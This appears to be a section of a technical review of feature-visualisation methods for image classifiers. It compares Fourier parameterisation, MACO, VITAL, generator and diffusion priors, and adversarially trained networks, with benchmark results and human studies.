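Ghiasi and colleagues used the same settings for dozens of networks. They also report Inception scores for the earlier comparison between Plug-In Inversion and penalties on total variation and pixel size. The score is high when a classifier labels individual images confidently and the whole set covers many classes. On the vision transformer, Plug-In Inversion scored 28.2 and the penalties scored 2.7. On ResMLP, the scores were 6.8 and 3.3. These tests used only classifiers, with no human raters.

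### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

The Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves and optimises their strengths. If z(ω) is the adjustable number for frequency ω, the wave's strength in the image is

X(ω) = w(ω) · z(ω).

The weight w(ω) is roughly 1/ω, so a z that describes a typical photograph has equal energy at all frequencies. The method builds in the correlation between colours by optimising uncorrelated mixtures of red, green and blue. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, a typical step changes brightness about five times as much as hue.

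If A(ω) is the strength of the wave at frequency ω in the unit's gradient, the gradient with respect to z(ω) is w(ω)A(ω). Converting a step in z back into pixels multiplies it by w(ω) again. Since w(ω) is proportional to 1/ω, a plain gradient step changes the image in proportion to A(ω)/ω². The quadratic total-variation penalty gives nearly the same proportions, but only once the optimisation has converged.

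The 2017 recipe uses the optimiser Adam, which at first changes all the numbers z(ω) by similar amounts at each step. Each wave in the image therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/ω, which matches how the amplitudes of waves in photographs vary with frequency. A pattern that alternates at every pixel grows 50 times more slowly than a wave 100 pixels long. If both kept growing at these rates, the alternating pattern would need all 2,560 steps of the recipe to reach the amplitude that the longer wave reaches in 51.

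### Does the parameterisation regularise or only speed up the search?

A total-variation penalty changes which image is best, but the Fourier parameterisation doesn't, because it can still represent every image and doesn't change the activation any image produces. If a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and large pixel values are penalised, pixel and Fourier searches both end at the unit's own filter, though the Fourier search takes longer to reach the filter's fine detail.

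Deep networks have many local optima, so the path of the search can determine where it ends. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the parameterisation changes the end point or only speeds up the search, and gives evidence for both. The pictures keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search may just be slow to converge. But with all other regularisers switched off, the parameterisation still seems to reduce fine patterns.

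The reduction in fine patterns does not prove that the parameterisation regularises, because a search that develops them slowly and stops early would give the same result. In practice, every search stops after a limited number of steps, so slowing a pattern's development has much the same effect as penalising it.

Fel and colleagues found evidence that the Fourier parameterisation only partly suppresses high-frequency patterns. They made ten Fourier visualisations for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class scores and averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The visualisations had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. The parameterisation can slow the growth of fine patterns, but these still appear when the network's gradient is strong enough at high frequencies.

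### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues responded by fixing the frequency strengths completely. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), writes each wave as

X(ω) = r(ω) · e^(iφ(ω)),

where r(ω) is the magnitude and φ(ω) the phase. It sets r(ω) to the average magnitude in a collection of photographs such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases. They chose this division because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

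MACO fixes the magnitudes of an image's Fourier components and optimises only their phases. If the image wraps around at its borders, the quadratic total-variation penalty depends only on those magnitudes, so it is the same for every picture MACO can produce. MACO therefore needs no penalty weight, and the phases can still line up to form sharp edges.

The constraint also removes information about the unit. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels, the best phases are those of the unit's filter, and the filter's magnitudes have no effect on the picture. Suppose one unit gives a fine wave ten times the weight of a broad wave, and another does the reverse. If their filters have the same phases, MACO produces the same picture for both. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

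Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the picture's overall contrast, so the picture cannot go blank where the content does not affect the unit's activation. MACO therefore adds a transparency mask, which averages the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole search and hides areas where that average is small.

### How MACO compares with earlier searches

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with a Fourier search and a pixel search, both of which used ten random transformations. MACO uses only two, random noise and random crops. The crops cover about 25% of the image on average, and their positions are random, so the search still includes shifts.

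They visualised 500 classes and used the network's middle layers to measure how far the pictures were from photographs of the same class. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Lower scores on both measures mean the pictures are closer to photographs. They then tested whether six other networks recognised the intended class. The last column shows the average result across those six networks.

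| Network | Distance from photographs: MACO / Fourier / pixels | FID: MACO / Fourier / pixels | Recognised by other networks: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 / 1,866 | 231 / 250 / 247 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 / 1,920 | 242 / 258 / 269 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 / 1,933 | 313 / 318 / 346 | 91% / 38% |

The first two measures give better scores to pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO directly copies one property of photographs. Even so, its advantage in FID is small, especially for ResNetV2. Recognition by other networks is better evidence that the pictures contain features of the right class.

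MACO relies heavily on the transformations. In a separate set of tests on FlexiViT, removing the crops raised FID from 208 to 299, and removing the noise as well raised it to 325. The Fourier search without transformations reached 313, so the magnitude constraint gave no advantage on this measure unless transformations were included. The class score meanwhile rose from 5.1 to 11.7, so the least natural pictures activated the unit most.

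MACO is also the newer method in the occlusion study with 174 participants mentioned earlier. Participants saw pictures for 19 classes from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and judged which of two partly covered photographs the network would favour. Compared with no pictures, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time with masked MACO pictures and 79% with unmasked ones. The Fourier pictures did not significantly improve the odds. This study is the strongest evidence from people for changing the prior, but it covers only class scores.

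Even with a fixed prior, the result depends heavily on the choice of unit. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. For a vision transformer, the network assigned the resulting picture to the predicted class in only 11% of cases. With six sparse autoencoder features, the figure was 99%. For ResNet-50, neurons did better than autoencoder features, at 92% against 83%. A poor picture can therefore come from an unsuitable choice of unit, which no image prior will correct.

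### Photographs as a starting point

Photographs can influence the search without any change to the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues kept total variation and jitter but started from averaged photographs instead of noise. They sorted about 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups by the activity they caused in a late layer, then averaged 15 photographs from each group. For "grocery store", starting from these averages gave separate pictures of the storefront and of different kinds of produce.

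The network labelled some of these pictures "custard apple" or "fig" more confidently than "grocery store", although the search was maximising the "grocery store" score. The starting image and the regularisers had enough influence to keep another class ahead of the target. Their influence makes the pictures more coherent, but it means a viewer can't attribute all the content to the target unit.

### VITAL: matching the activity of real photographs

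*VITAL* uses photographs throughout the search and does not maximise the unit's activation. For a class, it records the activations that 50 photographs produce in several layers. It then searches for an image whose channels have the same distribution of activations as the photographs.

Suppose a channel that detects ostrich heads has four positions. In the photographs, one position has an activation of 6 and the others have 0, so the target, sorted from low to high, is (0, 0, 0, 6). A picture with four heads might have activations of 5, 6, 5 and 6, which sort to (5, 5, 6, 6). The mean squared difference from the target is then (25 + 25 + 36 + 0)/4 = 21.5. A picture with one head, giving one activation of 6 and three of 0, has a difference of 0 wherever the head is.

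Matching therefore discourages repeated parts, which neither total variation nor jitter can do. But sorting discards the positions of the activations, so matching does not directly control how the parts fit together. *VITAL* reports unrealistic structure in pictures of a Persian cat and a husky, and difficulty with complex scenes such as an ambulance.

For a neuron inside the network, the reference images are small patches of photographs that activate it strongly. A background such as grass may be common in these patches. To exclude the background, the method multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron's response. In the beak example, grass would have a relevance score of 0.

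Using relevance to visualise class scores shows the trade-off between realism and faithfulness. For the mushroom class "agaric", matching activations alone produced a whole mushroom. Adding relevance left mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, which the network seemed to use for classification. The whole mushroom is easier for people to recognise, but its stem came from the reference photographs and was not important to the class score.

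### How VITAL compares with other methods

*VITAL* compares methods on five networks. One test uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to classify each picture. The baselines include MACO and a Fourier search with random crops. Another baseline, DeepInversion, uses total variation and jitter and also matches each channel's mean and variance to values stored in the network, so it works only for networks that store these values.

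| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | – | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | – | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | – | 56.0% | 65.8% |

Plug-In Inversion reached 38.5% on ViT-L-32 but only 11.0% on DenseNet121, so its pictures were not equally recognisable for every network.

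VITAL and DeepInversion can both use total variation and jitter, but VITAL matches whole distributions of activations, while DeepInversion matches only their means and variances. VITAL's pictures were much more recognisable. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised them slightly more often than real photographs. This shows that typical examples of a class score well on the test, even if they don't faithfully show what the network uses.

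Baseline scores also vary between studies. Six other networks recognised an average of 91% of the MACO pictures that Fel and colleagues made for ResNetV2. In the *VITAL* experiments, ResNet50 itself recognised only 29.4% of the MACO pictures made for it. The studies used different networks and programs, so these figures do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a baseline's score depends heavily on its implementation.

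In one experiment, adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively. ResNet50, the network the pictures are supposed to explain, still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. The reference photographs can therefore make a picture worse without changing how the network classifies it.

Two studies tested people. In the word-rating study mentioned earlier, the 58 participants also described some pictures without knowing the class. Their descriptions were closer to the correct class names for VITAL's pictures than for those from MACO or DeepInversion.

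The other study used an occlusion task with 42 participants. For nine inner neurons, they answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier pictures. For class scores, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. The study had no group without pictures, and this kind of task can be easy even without them. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without pictures were right 83% of the time, because one of the two patches often covered only background.

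### Image generators

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), some of the researchers behind center-biased regularization used a generator as the prior. The search changes the code c instead of the pixels:

ĉ = arg max a(G(c)),

where G(c) is the image that the generator makes from c. The unit's gradient passes back through the generator, which converts it into a change to the code. If the generator can't produce static, the search can't return it, even if static would activate the unit strongly.

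A trained generator restricts the image much more than total variation does, because it can capture how eyes, beaks and feathers fit together. But if the generator can draw feathers only as part of a bird, the visualisation of a unit that responds to feathers will show a whole bird. The researcher then can't tell whether the unit's response depends on the rest of the bird or the generator added it.

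*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* presents its pictures for CaffeNet's class outputs as highly interpretable to people. It is difficult to compare such pictures fairly with total variation using numerical scores. Fel and colleagues excluded generators from their benchmark because a learned prior pulls images towards photographs, which raises realism scores almost automatically. A better test would measure how well the pictures help people predict a unit's responses.

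A strong prior can also change which target works best. Researchers usually maximise a class's raw score, but *Feature Visualization* notes that the class's probability can be a principled target when the generative prior is very strong.

### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of searching for a peak

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They look for a distribution of images rather than the single best picture. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and it must otherwise be as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable an image from the new distribution is under that distribution than under the natural one.

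The solution is the activation-weighted distribution introduced earlier, proportional to p(x) · exp(γ · a(x)), and the required activation determines γ. Suppose 90% of photographs have an activation of 0, 10% have an activation of 1, and the average must be 0.5. Multiplying the probability of each active photograph by 9 and then rescaling makes active and inactive photographs equally likely overall. Within each group, the photographs' relative probabilities stay the same.

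The EnergyDPS method samples from an approximation of this distribution. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. The program calculates the unit's activation for that prediction and moves the noisy image in the direction that increases the activation. The published algorithm has no total-variation penalty or random shifts.

Sampling avoids the unusual images that can occur at the peak of a distribution, but it keeps the correlations between features. In the beak example, raising the average amount of beak by 1 raises the average amount of grass by 0.8. This accurately describes the photographs that activate the unit, but not what causes the activation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

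One study compared MACO, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features from DINOv3, a vision model. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that activate the feature. The study adjusted the methods to reach similar activations.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP, an image-quality score | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
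| NRQM, another image-quality score | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Human rating of interpretability, from 1 to 4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Only four people and two AI models gave ratings, and both groups preferred EnergyDPS. The raters judged whether four pictures had a clear common meaning, not whether that meaning predicted the feature's responses. The comparison did not include a search with total variation and jitter. In a separate two-dimensional simulation, a regularised search departed further from the known natural distribution than EnergyDPS did.

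Extra guidance can change a picture's content without changing the activation much. Zhou and colleagues guided the sampler with both a DINOv3 feature and a text description. Four pictures activated the feature at similar levels, between 16.1 and 17.7, but their content differed greatly and their match with the text ranged from 4.2 to 40.8. The text therefore largely determined which content appeared.

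### Which methods still use total variation or shifts

The newer methods replace total variation more often than they replace random shifts or crops:

| Method | Information from photographs | Total variation | Shifts or crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-In Inversion | None | No | Jitter |
| 2017 Fourier recipe | Typical frequency strengths and colour correlations | No | Jitter, with rotation and rescaling |
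| MACO | Average strength of each frequency | No | Random crops |
| Averaged starting image | 15 photographs for each picture | Yes | Jitter |
| VITAL | Activations from 50 photographs or patches | Weak penalty, mainly for inner neurons | Jitter |
| EnergyDPS | A trained diffusion model | No | None |

Better image statistics can replace total variation because both describe what images look like. The network still depends on its grid of positions, however, which is probably why jitter and cropping remain useful. They may be unnecessary with a diffusion model, which assigns very low probability to visible grid patterns, whatever their cause.

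### Networks trained against adversarial examples

Another approach changes the network instead of the search. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer even when training images contain small changes chosen to cause the largest errors. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) describe this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* as imposing a prior on the features the network learns. They report that the trained network's representations are approximately invertible and that researchers can visualise its features directly.

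The unit described earlier gives a broad pattern a weight of 1 and a fine pattern a weight of 10. Across photographs, the broad pattern typically changes the activation by 10 and the fine one by 5. If an attacker changes the strength of the broad pattern by one brightness level, the activation shifts by only 1, a tenth of that pattern's typical effect. The same change to the fine pattern shifts the activation by 10, twice its typical effect. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network to rely less on the fine pattern, and its gradient then contains less of that pattern.

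This is evidence that the noise depends partly on how the network was trained. If the same search on the same architecture gives noise after ordinary training and a readable picture after adversarial training, the search and the architecture, including its strides and pooling, cannot fully explain the noise. The learned weights must also affect how strongly fine patterns appear in the gradient.

The search still contributes to the noise. Jitter reduces grid patterns while the network's weights stay fixed, so at least some of the noise depends on how the program computes and combines the gradients. Adversarial training does not remove the noise completely. In the "ATM" example by Ghiasi and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still gave noisy pictures when the total-variation weight was too low.

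Ilyas and colleagues found that the noise in an ordinary network's visualisations can also reflect patterns that help it classify photographs. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such patterns, so the resulting network may recognise the same class from different features. A clear picture from that network therefore does not show what the ordinary network learned.
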